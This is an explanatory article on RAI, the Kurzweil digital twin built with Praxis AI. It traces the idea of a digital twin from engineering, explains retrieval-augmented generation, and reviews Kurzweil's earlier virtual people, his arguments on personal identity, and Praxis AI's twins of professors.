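# RAI, the digital twin of Ray Kurzweil built with Praxis AI

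## The two companies and the idea of a digital twin of a person

RAI is a conversational AI replica of Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor and futurist. His firm, Kurzweil Technologies, built it with Praxis AI, a Californian software company that makes replicas of teachers and other experts. The two companies announced RAI and the joint venture behind it on 6 July 2026 in a press release from Kurzweil Technologies (2026). RAI was to debut four days later in Geneva, during a half-hour talk by Kurzweil at the AI for Good Global Summit. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, organises the summit. ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026), a document from May, already lists Kurzweil among the speakers.

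RAI's makers call it a "digital twin". A digital twin of a person is software that answers in that person's manner, using their recorded words and often a copy of their voice and face. The makers' boldest claim is that RAI preserves "not simply what Ray Kurzweil knows, but how he thinks". A searchable archive of his books would hold much of what he knows, but RAI could show that it preserves how he thinks only by answering questions he has not answered in print. A twin's fidelity, meaning how closely its answers match those the person would give, is mostly in doubt on such questions.

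### Kurzweil and the companies

Kurzweil, born in New York in 1948, studied computer science and literature at MIT and became known for his reading machines. According to Lemelson-MIT's *Raymond Kurzweil*, he founded his first computer-products company in 1974 and developed software there that recognised printed letters in any typeface. Two years later he used it in a machine that read printed pages aloud to blind people. The musician Stevie Wonder was the first individual to buy one, and according to EBSCO, a conversation with Wonder revived Kurzweil's interest in computer music. They started Kurzweil Music Systems in 1982, with Wonder as adviser. In an interview with the American Foundation for the Blind, Kurzweil dates the company's K250 synthesizer to 1984. Lemelson-MIT calls the K250 the first electronic instrument to emulate a grand piano, while EBSCO calls it one of the first. Kurzweil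 also founded a speech-technology company in 1982, and Electronic Design's *Company Founder* credits it with bringing the first large-vocabulary speech-recognition system to market in 1987.

Most people now know Kurzweil for his forecasts. In books from *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) to *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he has written about accelerating computing power and the merging of people with machines. In an October 2025 lecture, reported in MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he put the full merger at 2045. He expects it to expand human intelligence a millionfold, which he calls "the singularity". He is a convenient subject for a digital twin because he has decades of books and lectures behind him and returns to a handful of signature predictions.

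Kurzweil launched Kurzweil Technologies in 1995 as an incubator for his research. Its companies sold, among other things, financial analysis software, a virtual patient for training and a "cyber poet". *Kurzweil Technologies, Inc*, a company profile, describes an umbrella organisation over several AI businesses. The company's older website similarly describes a research and development company working on pattern recognition, signal processing and related fields. By July 2026 the company said instead that it "advances the work, ideas, inventions, and future initiatives" of Kurzweil, so it promotes him as well as vouching for RAI as a faithful likeness of him.

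David James Clarke IV is chief executive and co-founder of Praxis AI. According to his biography in ASU+GSV Summit's *David James Clarke IV*, he has been a professor, worked as a technologist at Walt Disney Studios and built a career designing corporate learning platforms. The biography lists the University of Notre Dame, a group of 37 tribal colleges and the Concussion & CTE Foundation among the users of his company's twins. Training Magazine Network's *Speaker* describes the product as middleware, software that sits between a user's application and the AI models it calls. On that description, the underlying model can come from another company. Until 2026, Praxis AI worked mostly in education. A partner's press release, from AIRMEEZ (2025), places its twins in "education and workforce development", so a twin of a famous futurist is a departure from its earlier work.

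Praxis AI issued another press release, *California AI Company Unveils Praxis Human-First AI™* (2026), four days before the RAI announcement. "Human-First" is the company's marketing term for AI that starts from a named human source and stays under human oversight. Nearly everything in this account of Praxis AI comes from speaker biographies and press releases, which are good evidence of what the company sells but not of how well it works.

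### From engines to people

Engineers were the first to use the phrase "digital twin". *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), a chapter in a report by the US National Academies, traces it to planning work at NASA around 2010. The academies define a digital twin as a model that mimics a real system, takes in new data from it, makes predictions and informs decisions. Information must flow both ways between the model and the system. The standard example is an aircraft engine. Sensors record how a particular engine behaves in flight, and after landing engineers use the readings to update the model of that engine. The model predicts wear, mechanics service the engine accordingly, and the next flight produces new readings. A more familiar example, from the survey *Digital Twin AI* (2026), is Google Maps, which combines satellite images with GPS and live traffic data to keep its map of the roads current.

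*TwinVoice* (2025) describes how the concept then spread to AI agents that capture a person's preferences, personality and way of communicating. Earlier digital twins were corrected with regular measurements, but nobody regularly measures Kurzweil's opinions to correct a model of him. The builder has what Kurzweil chose to write or say to a particular audience in a particular year, and no instrument can record how he would answer a question nobody has asked him.

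One exception is the twin in *Design for a Digital Twin in Clinical Patient Care* (2025), which represents a patient and receives new medical data at each stage of treatment, like the engine's loop but slower. This works because the twin represents a medical condition, which doctors can measure. Helm, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried something closer to Kurzweil's case in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*. They argue that language models imitating members of Congress fully meet the academies' definition. Instead of sensors, they use a database of more than three million posts from the members' official accounts, updated daily. They say the return flow could come from outsiders who use the models' vote predictions to decide which members to approach. The argument is ingenious, but official accounts record what a politician's office wants to publish, which can differ from what the politician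 thinks.

Not all engineers use the strict meaning either. In one paper, NASA authors call frequent automatic updates desirable but think that requiring them would needlessly limit the idea to systems rich in data. A model calibrated once, from an inspection or a 3D scan, can still be useful. Several experts told the National Academies that the term has no agreed definition. It would be pedantic, then, to object to the word, but there is still a practical difference. An error in a person's twin can go uncorrected until somebody asks the person, whereas the next flight will expose an error in an engine's twin.

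### Building a twin of a person

A digital twin's sentences come from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue text. The model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Its training text covers subjects as varied as pensions and pianos, and probably includes a fair amount about Kurzweil because he is famous. The other parts of the twin steer this general program towards one person.

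The builder begins by collecting books, articles, interviews and lecture transcripts. Even at this step, it can become unclear whose words are whose. A web page titled *Ray Kurzweil* carries the transcript of a talk he gave in Barcelona in March 2025. One AI model transcribed the recording. Another then split the text into paragraphs and improved the spelling and grammar, and was instructed to keep the original wording except for the "ums". The result is probably close to what he said, but a twin built on it would be quoting two programs' version of his words.

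Next, the builder cuts the texts into short pieces and indexes them. In *PersonaAI* (2025), a system for making avatars from a user's own data, each piece is at most 200 characters long and overlaps its neighbour by a quarter, so a thought cut at the boundary of one piece may still appear whole in the other. A small program then converts each piece into an "embedding", here a list of 384 numbers. Pieces with similar meanings get similar lists. The system stores each list with the text, its date and the user it belongs to.

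When someone asks a question, the software converts the question into numbers in the same way and looks for the stored pieces nearest to it. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in space:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the question's list and p is a stored piece's list. The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the denominator removes the effect of the arrows' lengths. A value near 1 means that the arrows point in almost the same direction. In a process called retrieval-augmented generation, the software finds the few stored pieces that best match the question and gives them to the language model, along with the question, to use in its answer.

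The model also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that come before the user's question. Helm and colleagues used a single sentence that told the model it was a US congressperson and gave the member's name. *A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (Wampfler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a much longer prompt for Digital Einstein, an animated Albert Einstein the team built at ETH Zurich. It sets out the role, location, scene, date, visitor's appearance, a description of the picture on display and five snippets from past conversations, followed by rules on tone and on what to do if the visitor falls silent. For this kind of steering, Praxis AI has a thirty-question behaviour assessment that professors fill in, which Clarke mentions in Instructure's *PraxisAI*.

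Helm and colleagues measured how much the prompt and the retrieval each contribute. They gave a model the first 20 characters of a real post and had it write the rest, first with a generic prompt, then with the member's name, then with the name and one earlier post by the same member. On average, each addition made the results harder to tell from real posts. With both, the imitations of 16 out of 100 members were at least as hard to tell from the real posts as two batches of real posts were from each other. The test somewhat overstates the benefit of retrieval because, as the paper describes it, the software picked the earlier post for its similarity to the post the model was supposed to write. A twin answering a new question has no such post to search with.

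The voice and face come last and are now the easy part. *Avatar V* (2026), a commercial video system, needs as little as ten seconds of recorded speech. It extracts a numerical profile of the speaker's timbre, rhythm, pace and accent from the recording, generates audio of the new text in that voice, and uses the audio to animate an image of the person. Digital Einstein adds a stage in which a second language model labels each answer with one of seven emotions so that the voice and face can match. Newer designs merge some of these steps. *RePlay* (2026), for example, builds on a spoken-dialogue model that takes a voice sample and written instructions together.

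### Retrieval or fine-tuning

A builder can also change the language model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller body of text, here the person's own. This adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it tends to continue any text in that person's manner. Wampfler and colleagues used both approaches, prompting a large commercial model, GPT-4o, and fine-tuning a smaller one, Llama 3 8B, as a backup that could run without the cloud. GPT-4o wrote all the fine-tuning text, which consisted of conversations on 62 topics from Einstein's life and work, so the smaller model learned to imitate GPT-4o's portrayal of Einstein.

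Retrieval is easier to maintain than fine-tuning. *Expert Mind* (2026), a design for preserving the knowledge of energy-industry experts, points out that retrieval keeps knowledge in a store outside the model, so the builder can add to it without retraining. If Kurzweil revises a forecast, someone adds a file, whereas a fine-tuned model has to be retrained and may still repeat the old forecast.

Retrieval also helps with provenance, a record of which source a statement came from, because the software can log the passages it gives the model and show them to the user. Fine-tuning uses the texts to adjust millions or billions of numbers in the model, and the sentences it then produces come with no record of which book they came from. The retrieval log proves that the model received a passage, but not that the answer follows from it.

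The evidence on likeness is mixed. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reviews two earlier attempts to imitate people from their private messages. In one, fine-tuning beat prompting. In the other, fine-tuning captured everyday chat style better, while methods based on retrieval and memory did better on personal opinions and preferences. People will mostly want opinions from a twin of Kurzweil, which would favour retrieval, though a builder could combine it with fine-tuning. The two companies say that their approach "maintains provenance", but in the announcement they don't name RAI's underlying language model or the method they used to adapt it.

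### One question, worked through

In this invented example, a 60-year-old woman in 2026 asks a twin of Kurzweil whether to draw her pension now or wait until she is 70. The answer below is also invented, and RAI may work differently. For simplicity, the store holds only the MIT report of Kurzweil's October 2025 lecture.

The relevant passage is Kurzweil's forecast that by about 2032 medicine will give people back a year of life for each year they live. That sentence is about 250 characters long, so a 200-character limit splits it in two. The report then adds his qualification that the advances will start with people who look after their health most diligently. This falls in a separate piece, which doesn't explain what "these advances" are. The search might return the start of the forecast, the qualification, and a remark that health and medicine will see one of AI's bigger near-term effects.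 It would find nothing on pensions because the store has nothing about them. The system prompt tells the model to answer as Ray Kurzweil, in the first person and with his usual optimism, and the model produces five sentences.

| Sentence in the invented answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| "By roughly 2032 you'll get back a year for every year you live." | Kurzweil's forecast, close to his own words, from a retrieved piece |
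| "You will be 66 then." | Arithmetic by the language model, from the age the woman gave |
| "It will start with people who are diligent about their health." | Kurzweil's view in the MIT reporter's words; the report quotes him only for "start" |
| "A pension usually pays more per month if you draw it later." | The model's general training; nothing in the store |
| "So I would wait until 70." | No source; the model joined the forecast to the pension rule and wrote "I" |

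If the search had returned only its best match, the third sentence would probably have been missing, and she would have received the forecast without its qualification. The cloned voice reads all five sentences in the same tone. A link to the lecture beside the first sentence would be accurate, but it would also make the last sentence seem better supported than it is.

The last sentence is also the one that answers her question, and it may be what Kurzweil would say. But he expects the gains to go first to people who take care of their health, so he could just as well tell her to draw the pension now and spend it on staying healthy until 2032. Both answers are consistent with the three retrieved pieces, and only Kurzweil could say which one he would give.

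## Kurzweil's earlier virtual people, 2001 to 2024

Kurzweil presented his first virtual person, Ramona, 25 years before RAI. She was a fictional woman with her own life story who sang on stage and answered questions on a website. His second virtual person was a chatbot that represented his dead father and drew on his father's papers. During the same years, Kurzweil asked in his books whether a perfect copy of a person would be that person, and concluded that it would not be if the original were still alive.

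### Ramona

Ramona was a virtual woman whom Kurzweil controlled on stage with his own movements and voice. *Digital Diva* (Panos, 2001) traces her to the previous year's Siggraph, a computer graphics conference where Kurzweil saw new tools for scanning people and for "digital puppetry". More than 50 people then worked on the act. A scanning firm recorded the body and many facial expressions of a woman on Kurzweil's staff. During a performance, magnetic sensors tracked Kurzweil's movements, and software applied them to the scanned body on a large screen behind him. Other software recognised the speech sounds in his singing and shaped Ramona's face to match, and another program changed his voice into a woman's. His daughter Amy controlled the movements of three backup dancers, modelled on a scan of Richard Saul Wurman, who ran the TED conference.

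Ramona made her debut at that conference in Monterey, California, in February 2001. Kurzweil performed as her, so the thinking she expressed was entirely his own. She sang Jefferson Airplane's "White Rabbit", according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*. Panos reports that other equipment in the theatre disturbed the magnetic sensors and made her image ripple, so Kurzweil kept dancing to stop anyone noticing. Mix announced another appearance on 21 April at a music and internet fair in Madison Square Garden.

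The Ramona on the web was a program that hosted KurzweilAI.net, a site about the future of intelligence that Kurzweil launched at the same conference. Visitors typed questions and she replied aloud, with moving lips and suitable facial expressions. According to the launch announcement, Kurzweil AI Network's *KurzweilAI.Net Showcases Leading Visionaries, Features Ramona* (2001), she could explain hundreds of topics, such as artificial intelligence, and supply articles, glossary definitions and links. A map on the site showed how the topics were related. She also took questions about her own life, including her career as a virtual rock star.

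Outside companies provided the face, the map and the conversation engine. The announcement includes no sample conversation and doesn't describe how the engine matched questions to answers. But it describes Ramona as "programmed to verbally explain" her topics, so people probably wrote the explanations in advance. That would make her similar to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used keywords and fixed rules. She would have had an explanation ready for nanotechnology, one of the site's topics, but probably not for unrelated subjects such as pensions.

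Ramona had a voice, a face and a stock of Kurzweil's ideas, but there was no real Ramona to compare her answers with. *Human-First Digital Twin Makes Its Debut on Center Stage* (2026), Kurzweil Technologies' announcement of RAI, nevertheless presents RAI as "the next evolution of that journey". It also credits Ramona with introducing conversational AI and speech synthesis, among other concepts. That credit is too generous, because ELIZA held conversations more than 30 years before Ramona, and Kurzweil's own reading machine produced speech in the 1970s.

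The same announcement dates Ramona's release on the web to 2002, which is a year late. Kurzweil AI Network announced the site on 22 February 2001 with Ramona already installed as its host. Three days earlier, the company had emailed an invitation to watch her stage debut, and Foresight Institute's *Webcast of Kurzweil image transformation demo* (2001) preserves that email. By August, Panos was describing her as the new site's resident avatar. Kurzweil's own online archive, the Kurzweil Library, also gives 2001 as the year of her design in *virtual girl Ramona* (2018). Kurzweil Technologies, which made the error in its announcement, was the parent company of Kurzweil AI Network.

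### Fredric Kurzweil's papers

Fredric (Fred) Kurzweil was a Jewish pianist and conductor from Vienna. An American philanthropist, Gertrude Sumner Ely, heard him perform there in 1937. The Nazis annexed Austria the next year, and Ely sponsored his US visa, according to NPR's *Using AI, cartoonist Amy Kurzweil connects with deceased grandfather in 'Artificial'* (2023). He took almost nothing with him. He died of heart disease in 1970, aged 57, when his son Ray was 22. He had thrown away almost nothing in America, and he left letters, lectures, concert programmes, financial ledgers and journals.

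Ray stored the papers for half a century. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he counts 50 boxes at home, which include his father's bills and doctoral thesis. *The avatar of my father* (2009), a comment on a *Rolling Stone* profile, describes his hope of a reunion with his father after the singularity. As he describes the plan in *Machines of Loving Grace*, microscopic robots would collect DNA from around the grave. Others would enter Ray's brain and reconstruct his memories of his father, and an AI would combine all of this with the documents.

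The chatbot he actually built was based only on the documents. NPR dates the start of the project to 2016. Google engineers helped, since Kurzweil worked there. In a 2024 podcast on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, he recalls that Google's co-founder Larry Page had offered to buy his two-week-old company. In their essay *Chatbots of the dead*, Amy Kurzweil and Daniel Story write that she and Ray digitised Fred's original writing in 2018.

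Amy, a cartoonist, never met her grandfather. She photographed his papers, taught herself to read his handwriting, and typed it out. She understood the theory behind the bot but had little direct access to it. In The Rumpus interview *AI as Memoir* (2024), she said she still didn't know exactly how the engineers had used her archive. She learned from the bot that the information in AI comes from people who may know nothing about code, including Mary Lou, who held the keys to the storage unit.

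Users of Fredbot typed a question into a web page and received a written reply. The family had found no recording of Fred's voice. Recordings of his performances exist, but the bot included none of his music. The bot has never been open to the public.

### Choosing sentences or composing them

Those who describe how Fredbot worked agree that it did not compose its own sentences. *Simulation = Memory + Emotion* records a conversation in which Amy explains to her father, Ray, that the algorithm searches Fred's writings, returns passages from them and "does not create new language". Her later essay calls the bot "selective", meaning that it replied only with sentences Fred had written. NPR, whose reporter interviewed both Ray and Amy, gives the same account. Two less technical descriptions suggest that the bot did compose sentences. The bookshop Book & Mortar's description of Amy's memoir, *Artificial*,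 has it writing "in Fred's voice", and Ray told NPR that his father "would actually answer something similar to what I remember he would have said".

Fredbot therefore stopped at retrieval, and no language model wrote an answer from the passages it found.

In the one exchange NPR prints, Amy asks what Fred loves most about music, and the bot returns a line of his about melody, "the element which makes the most direct appeal", which people remember and go on to whistle and hum. Fred was making a general point about what listeners remember, perhaps for a lecture, and he doesn't say in it that melody was what he loved. The words are all his, but they read as a personal admission because the software placed them after Amy's question.

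The bot also took on the tone of whichever documents happened to be in the boxes. The Georgia Review's *on Artificial* recounts that Amy, in her book, remarks that the bot makes her grandfather sound like a cover letter, then reflects that he really was applying for jobs all the time. Someone who knew Fred only through the bot would have seen a man always presenting himself to employers, and might have missed how he wrote to his family.

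Ray thought the dialogues sounded like his father. This is weak evidence of fidelity, because Fred wrote every sentence of the replies, and they would almost certainly sound like him even if he would not have chosen them as answers to those questions. Ray was the only one of the two who could judge, and he was relying on memories from before he was 23. In a 2024 interview he was more cautious and called the experience "a little bit like talking to him". PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* treated "a little bit" as an admission that the replica was not really like the man.

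A big advantage of a selective design is that each reply comes from a document, which a user could in principle read in full. The bot can quote Fred misleadingly, but it can't invent an opinion for him. It also has nothing to offer on subjects he never wrote about. In the pension example, a selective twin of Kurzweil could have returned his forecast about life expectancy, but not the advice to wait until 70. Amy found Fredbot "surprising but not endless" because Fred had left a limited amount of writing.

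A "generative" design composes new sentences that resemble the person's own. It can take up unfamiliar questions, connect ideas and hold a flowing conversation, but it can also attribute words to someone who never said them and can't object. Amy had felt this problem as a writer, because the living people in her books could check what she wrote about them, but Fred could not check her or an algorithm that took liberties with his language. She still took some liberties in the book, where she plays the part of the algorithm and writes lines that Fred might have said.

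Kurzweil and Story relate that in 2016 Eugenia Kuyda made a chatbot from the text messages of her friend Roman Mazurenko, who had died in a traffic accident. The first version selected his real sentences, and later versions generated new ones. By the time of his recorded conversation with Amy, Ray was also enthusiastic about GPT-3, an early large language model, because it could emulate a person when given a sample of them. Amy told NPR in 2023 that Fredbot's technology had seemed like science fiction when she began her book but was already outdated.

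A builder can also mix the two, for instance by using the person's real sentences and letting the model write only the words that join them. Kurzweil and Story imagine a grandchild doing this. It sounds like a sensible compromise, but it loses part of the advantage of selection unless the software marks which words are the person's and which are the model's. Even a joining word such as "so" or "because" can attribute reasoning to the person that they never made.

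### Amy Kurzweil's book

*Artificial: A Love Story* (2023) took Amy seven years and has 368 drawn pages. Her main conclusion about the bot is that it was a kind of memoir with several authors: Fred, herself, her father, many Google engineers and possibly others she doesn't know about. This is a better description than "a simulation of Fred", because what "Fred" said depended partly on which boxes someone chose to open and how someone else decided the search would rank a passage.

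Father and daughter disagree about how far such a project could go. In the book, as The Georgia Review summarises it, Ray holds that "a person is a series of patterns" and Amy answers, "A person is not information". Ray accepts that Fredbot was limited but blames the shortage of data. He expects technology eventually to record every aspect of experience, including smells, movements and what happens in people's guts. Amy suspects that the recording would still miss something about being a person, though she told The Rumpus that nobody knows.

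Kurzweil and Story think it is a mistake to aim for the most realistic likeness possible. They compare a chatbot to an actor who has studied a part, and point out that no actor's portrayal is definitive. They imagine a grandchild who builds two bots of the same grandfather, one for his sense of humour and the other for his experience of the Second World War. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a twin preserves how someone thinks, at least until we know which side of that person it is meant to show.

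In the last chapter of *Artificial*, Ray tells Amy that he is building a chatbot of himself. By February 2024, Amy told The Rumpus, it was possible to talk to his books, or "his official writing self", which she thought "obviously so limited". She had not tried it, "Because he's right there." Kurzweil was working on a conversational version of himself at least two years before RAI appeared. Fredbot and this bot of his books both began with a real person's words, which makes them much closer to RAI than Ramona, the forerunner singled out in the 2026 announcement.

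### You 2

Fredbot was made from the writings a man left behind, but in his books Kurzweil mostly discusses replicas made by copying the brain itself. *The Singularity Is Nearer* calls the beings that would result "replicants". Kurzweil had already used two thought experiments in *How to Create a Mind* to work through what they would mean for the original person. The passage also appeared separately as Kurzweil (2012), *This is your brain on neural implants*.

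In the first thought experiment, someone scans your brain while you sleep and records every important detail, and anything in your body that affects your state of mind. They install the resulting "mind file" in an artificial body that looks and moves like you. In the morning you meet this copy, whom Kurzweil calls You 2. You 2 remembers your life and is pleased with the new body, and your friends can't tell the difference. But you would still mind if someone disposed of the old body, because you are in it. Kurzweil concludes that You 2 is conscious but is a different person, and that the two of you have different experiences and diverge from the moment of copying.

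In the second experiment, surgeons replace a small part of your brain with an artificial unit. Similar implants already treat Parkinson's disease and deafness. You wake up with a slightly better memory, and nobody would say that you had become somebody else. You then have more operations until no biological part remains. Each operation preserved all your patterns and connections, and there was never a second person. Kurzweil concludes that you are still you.

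But the person at the end of the second experiment is exactly like You 2. The difficulty is easiest to see as four statements:

1. You 2 is not you.
2. The person at the end of the gradual replacement is you.
3. That person and You 2 have the same patterns in the same kind of artificial material.
4. Who someone is depends only on their present patterns and material.

The four claims cannot all be true. If the third and fourth are true, then either both of these people are you or neither is, which contradicts the first two.

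In 2012 Kurzweil in effect gives up the fourth. The pattern's history now matters as well, because a pattern that changes slowly and without a break remains the same person, while a copy in a second body does not. He argues that the body already changes this way. The lining of the small intestine replaces its cells in about a week, and neurons last but their molecules turn over within a month. The pattern persists, like the shape that water makes in a river, and artificial parts would only continue the natural turnover.

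Elsewhere he gives up the second statement instead. In *Who am I + What am I*, Kurzweil (2023) tells the same story about a copy, "Ray 2", and agrees that Ray 2 is not him. He then reasons that gradual replacement has the same result as copying him and destroying the original, so it too "means the end of me". Since his body replaces its own matter all the time, he has to ask whether someone who merely resembles him is constantly taking his place. He ends with "Well, you see the problem" and offers no solution.

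Kurzweil probably saw a dilemma first and by 2012 thought that continuity had solved it, rather than changing his mind later. The essay's web page carries a 2023 date but marks the essay itself as undated, and the opening words on the "ordered and chaotic collection of molecules" nearly match a passage that Nautilus quotes from his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, returns to the transfer of memories and personality to a digital medium, and Publishers Weekly notes that this raises questions about the result.

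On either version, a replica of a living person is someone or something other than that person. RAI describes itself as "a continuation of the conversation", but it could be at most a Ray 2, and only if it were made from a scan of Kurzweil's brain.

### Two objections

If a scan can produce one You 2, it can produce ten. If each of them really were you, they would all be the same person, even though one could be asleep in Boston while another gave a talk in Geneva. Two different people can't both be identical to a single original. Kurzweil agrees, and says that none of the copies is you. This works well against the copying case, but he then has to rely on continuity to argue that a patient who undergoes gradual replacement remains the same person.

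The philosopher Susan Schneider challenges Kurzweil on this point. In her book *Artificial You*, a dying patient has her body duplicated and her brain uploaded, and Schneider argues that the duplicate is a different person. According to the Philosophers' Magazine piece of the same name, she finds the view that we are patterns more realistic once it includes continuity in space and time. But that version still offers no principled way to distinguish an upload, which the patient doesn't survive, from a series of small enhancements, which she presumably does.

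If surgeons replaced 1% of your brain every night for 100 nights, Kurzweil would say that you survive. But replacing all of it in one night looks very much like making You 2 and disposing of you. What if they did it in two nights, half at a time, or in ten? He gives no speed in his argument at which survival stops, and it would be strange for a person's existence to depend on whether the operation took nine nights or ten.

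In the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's version of an old puzzle, a ship's crew replace its planks one by one while somebody saves the old planks and builds a second ship from them. In the same way, the surgeons could keep every piece of your brain alive and reassemble the pieces after the hundredth night. The biological brain that wakes up would also have an excellent claim to be you. Kurzweil could reply that you are the artificial brain, because it kept working throughout and the pieces did not, so only its stream of experience is unbroken. That seems a fair reply, but it makes the stream of experience count for more than the pattern, and he offers no way to observe the stream from outside.

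In *Dialog from Chapter 7 of "The Singularity is Near"*, an imaginary discussion from his 2005 book, Kurzweil asks why he is conscious of this particular person's experiences and not, say, those of the singer Alanis Morissette. The imagined Sigmund Freud asks whether he would like to be Alanis Morissette, and the imagined Charles Darwin calls Kurzweil's question a tautology. Kurzweil concedes that his question is starting to sound meaningless, but says it is still what he really wonders about.

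The other objection is that a replica might talk exactly as Kurzweil does and have no conscious experiences at all. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Intelligence Unbound* separates the question of whether an uploaded mind would be conscious from the question of whether the person it came from would survive. Kurzweil answers the two questions differently for You 2, which he thinks is conscious but is not you.

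Kurzweil largely accepts that behaviour can't settle whether a machine is conscious. In *Who am I + What am I* he writes that no objective detector of consciousness is possible without built-in philosophical assumptions, and that he only assumes other humans are conscious. He expects people to accept machines as conscious once they show all the subtle cues that humans do, but calls this "a political and psychological prediction". In a podcast interview with Lex Fridman, he says that a machine would convince him if it passed a valid Turing test, in which a judge converses with a machine and a human and tries to tell which is which. The two positions are compatible because he could be convinced without having proof.

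Kurzweil argues that consciousness probably comes from the way the brain arranges information. In a passage of *The Singularity Is Nearer* quoted by The New Republic, he compares a mind to an image file, which looks the same whether it is on a floppy disk or a USB drive. If he is right, a digital copy of the brain would need the right arrangement but no particular protein, and he expects researchers to spend the next two decades working out how much detail is enough. The comparison assumes that consciousness is only an arrangement, which critics deny. An image file keeps everything that matters about a picture because a picture is only an arrangement of colours, but a picture of a fire gives off no heat. The dispute is over whether a digital copy of a brain would keep consciousness, as the file keeps the picture, or lose it, as a picture of a fire loses the heat.

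Even if the comparison holds, it applies only to a replica that copies the brain's arrangement. A chatbot that works from a man's letters copies some of his brain's output but arranges its information quite differently. Fredbot could search, but nobody needs to suppose it was conscious. A twin that uses a language model is a harder case because its behaviour is much richer, but its inner workings still weren't copied from the person it imitates.

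In his last reply, Kurzweil argues that if there is a plausible chance that an entity is conscious, "the safest moral choice is to assume that it is", because we would otherwise risk tormenting a sentient being. This may be good advice on how to treat a replicant, but it is not evidence that the replicant has a mind, let alone the original person's mind.

### What he predicted, and by when

At Ramona's launch in 2001, Kurzweil predicted that "over the next several years" people would hold spoken conversations with virtual personalities on websites and over the phone. These personalities would serve as personal assistants and sales clerks. He was right that spoken assistants would come, but they took longer than he predicted. Apple's Siri, the first that many people used, came out in 2011.

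Kurzweil's dates for replicas of particular people come mainly from *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and his most distant predictions are the most extravagant. DT Next's *A.I. Will Fix the World. The Catch?* summarizes him as predicting that by the early 2040s people will be able to upload their whole brains to the cloud or into the skull of a replicant, and might choose to recreate a dead person. In the 2040s and 2050s, according to a passage in Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, people will rebuild their bodies and brains to go far beyond biology. Replicants may "eventually" live in augmented biological bodies grown from the original person's DNA, which is presumably how the samples from Fred's grave would be used.

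ChannelNews' *Tech Expert Predicts Alarming Future Of AI* reports that Kurzweil expects "highly realistic" non-biological recreations of people by the end of the 2020s, the nearest date in his forecasts. Xataka On's *An Expert Predicted the Arrival of the iPhone Years in Advance* describes these as digital twins that faithfully emulate a person's personality. Neither article gives a test for "highly realistic" or "faithfully", so the forecast is hard to score. A system that repeats Kurzweil's best-known predictions in his own voice might seem highly realistic to a conference audience but unconvincing to his daughter.

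In *Who am I + What am I*, Kurzweil imagines a copy of himself good enough to pass "a Ray Kurzweil Turing test". The judges would presumably have to know him well and ask about things he hasn't already discussed in public. He means the test for a full copy of his brain and body, but people could also try it on a chatbot.

In a 2024 interview that PC Gamer quotes, Kurzweil said that he intended to create a replicant of himself, and that he thought everyone would have the same option in the late 2020s.

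## Praxis AI's twins of professors, 2023 to 2025

In 2024, while Kurzweil was forecasting replicas for everyone, Praxis AI was already selling digital twins of living university professors. Students mostly asked the twins about deadlines and assignments. Praxis AI reports that most students used them and that class averages rose by a full letter grade. These figures all come from the company, which has described no controlled trial.

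### From Pria to a professor's twin

Praxis AI's first teaching assistant was Pria, which students open within Canvas, the software many universities use for course materials, assignments and grades. According to Praxis AI's *Partner Listing* on the Canvas website, Pria helps with coursework, coding and research, can speak and listen, and draws on earlier conversations. In a comment below the listing, Alex Feltus, a professor of genetics and biochemistry at Clemson University, writes that he has used Pria in his bioinformatics courses since January 2023.

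A university can add Pria to Canvas through LTI, a standard for connecting outside tools to course software, so that students click on it like any other course activity. Or it can add a little code to its Canvas design to put a Pria icon on every page. Praxis AI recommends the icon. Clarke, Praxis AI's chief executive, told Canvas's maker, Instructure, that going directly to schools or students "really doesn't work". After the two companies became closer partners, Praxis AI ran 60 or 70 pilots in autumn 2023.

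Each professor could give Pria a new name, logo and personality. According to Instructure, Feltus's students could talk to a 19th-century steampunk professor who follows Sherlock Holmes, and in the spring they would get a twin of Feltus himself. The change was apparently small, since both were the same assistant with different instructions and materials. Clarke dates the launch of the twin platform to April 2024. By mid-2025, a newer listing on Canvas Community advertised a digital twin for every instructor.

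### How a twin answers a student

A professor first answers the thirty-question assessment of personality and behaviour to set up a twin, and some also supply videos and course materials. An algorithm turns all this into instructions for the language model, Clarke explains in *Professors’ AI twins loosen schedules, boost grades*, an EdScoop news report from March 2025. Thirty answers are probably enough to tell whether a professor is formal or jokes a lot, but are unlikely to be enough to predict what the professor would make of a disputed result in genetics.

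The twin's knowledge of the course comes from retrieval. In an entry for the Stevie Awards, a business prize, Praxis AI says that a professor can import an entire Canvas course as one file. Pria searches this material before it uses the language model, and cites outside sources from a list of 28, including Google Scholar and WolframAlpha.

Praxis AI calls the result "hallucination-free", meaning that Pria doesn't invent facts, but a model can still add unsupported conclusions to what it retrieves, as in the invented answer about pensions. Feltus told Instructure that the design doesn't "rely on a large language model", although Pria was using GPT-4 Turbo, a large language model from OpenAI, to choose among the sources.

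Praxis AI's middleware sits between the student and the language model, so it can remove identifying information before a question reaches the model. Clarke says in Anthropic's undated case study, *Praxis AI pioneers AI-driven education with Claude in Amazon Bedrock*, that Praxis AI anonymises all of this information. That would hide the name on the account, but a student may still identify herself in what she writes, for example by explaining that she missed Tuesday's lab because of a seizure.

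Clarke also told EdScoop that professors' material stays in an "IP vault" and never goes to the language model. This can't be literally true, because retrieval gives the model passages from that material. He probably means that the model's supplier doesn't keep the passages or train on them.

Professors can read their twins' answers afterwards and correct them. This is a valuable safeguard because professors know best what they would have said. But Clarke gives a figure of 2,000 questions a week for one social sciences class, and few professors would read that many answers.

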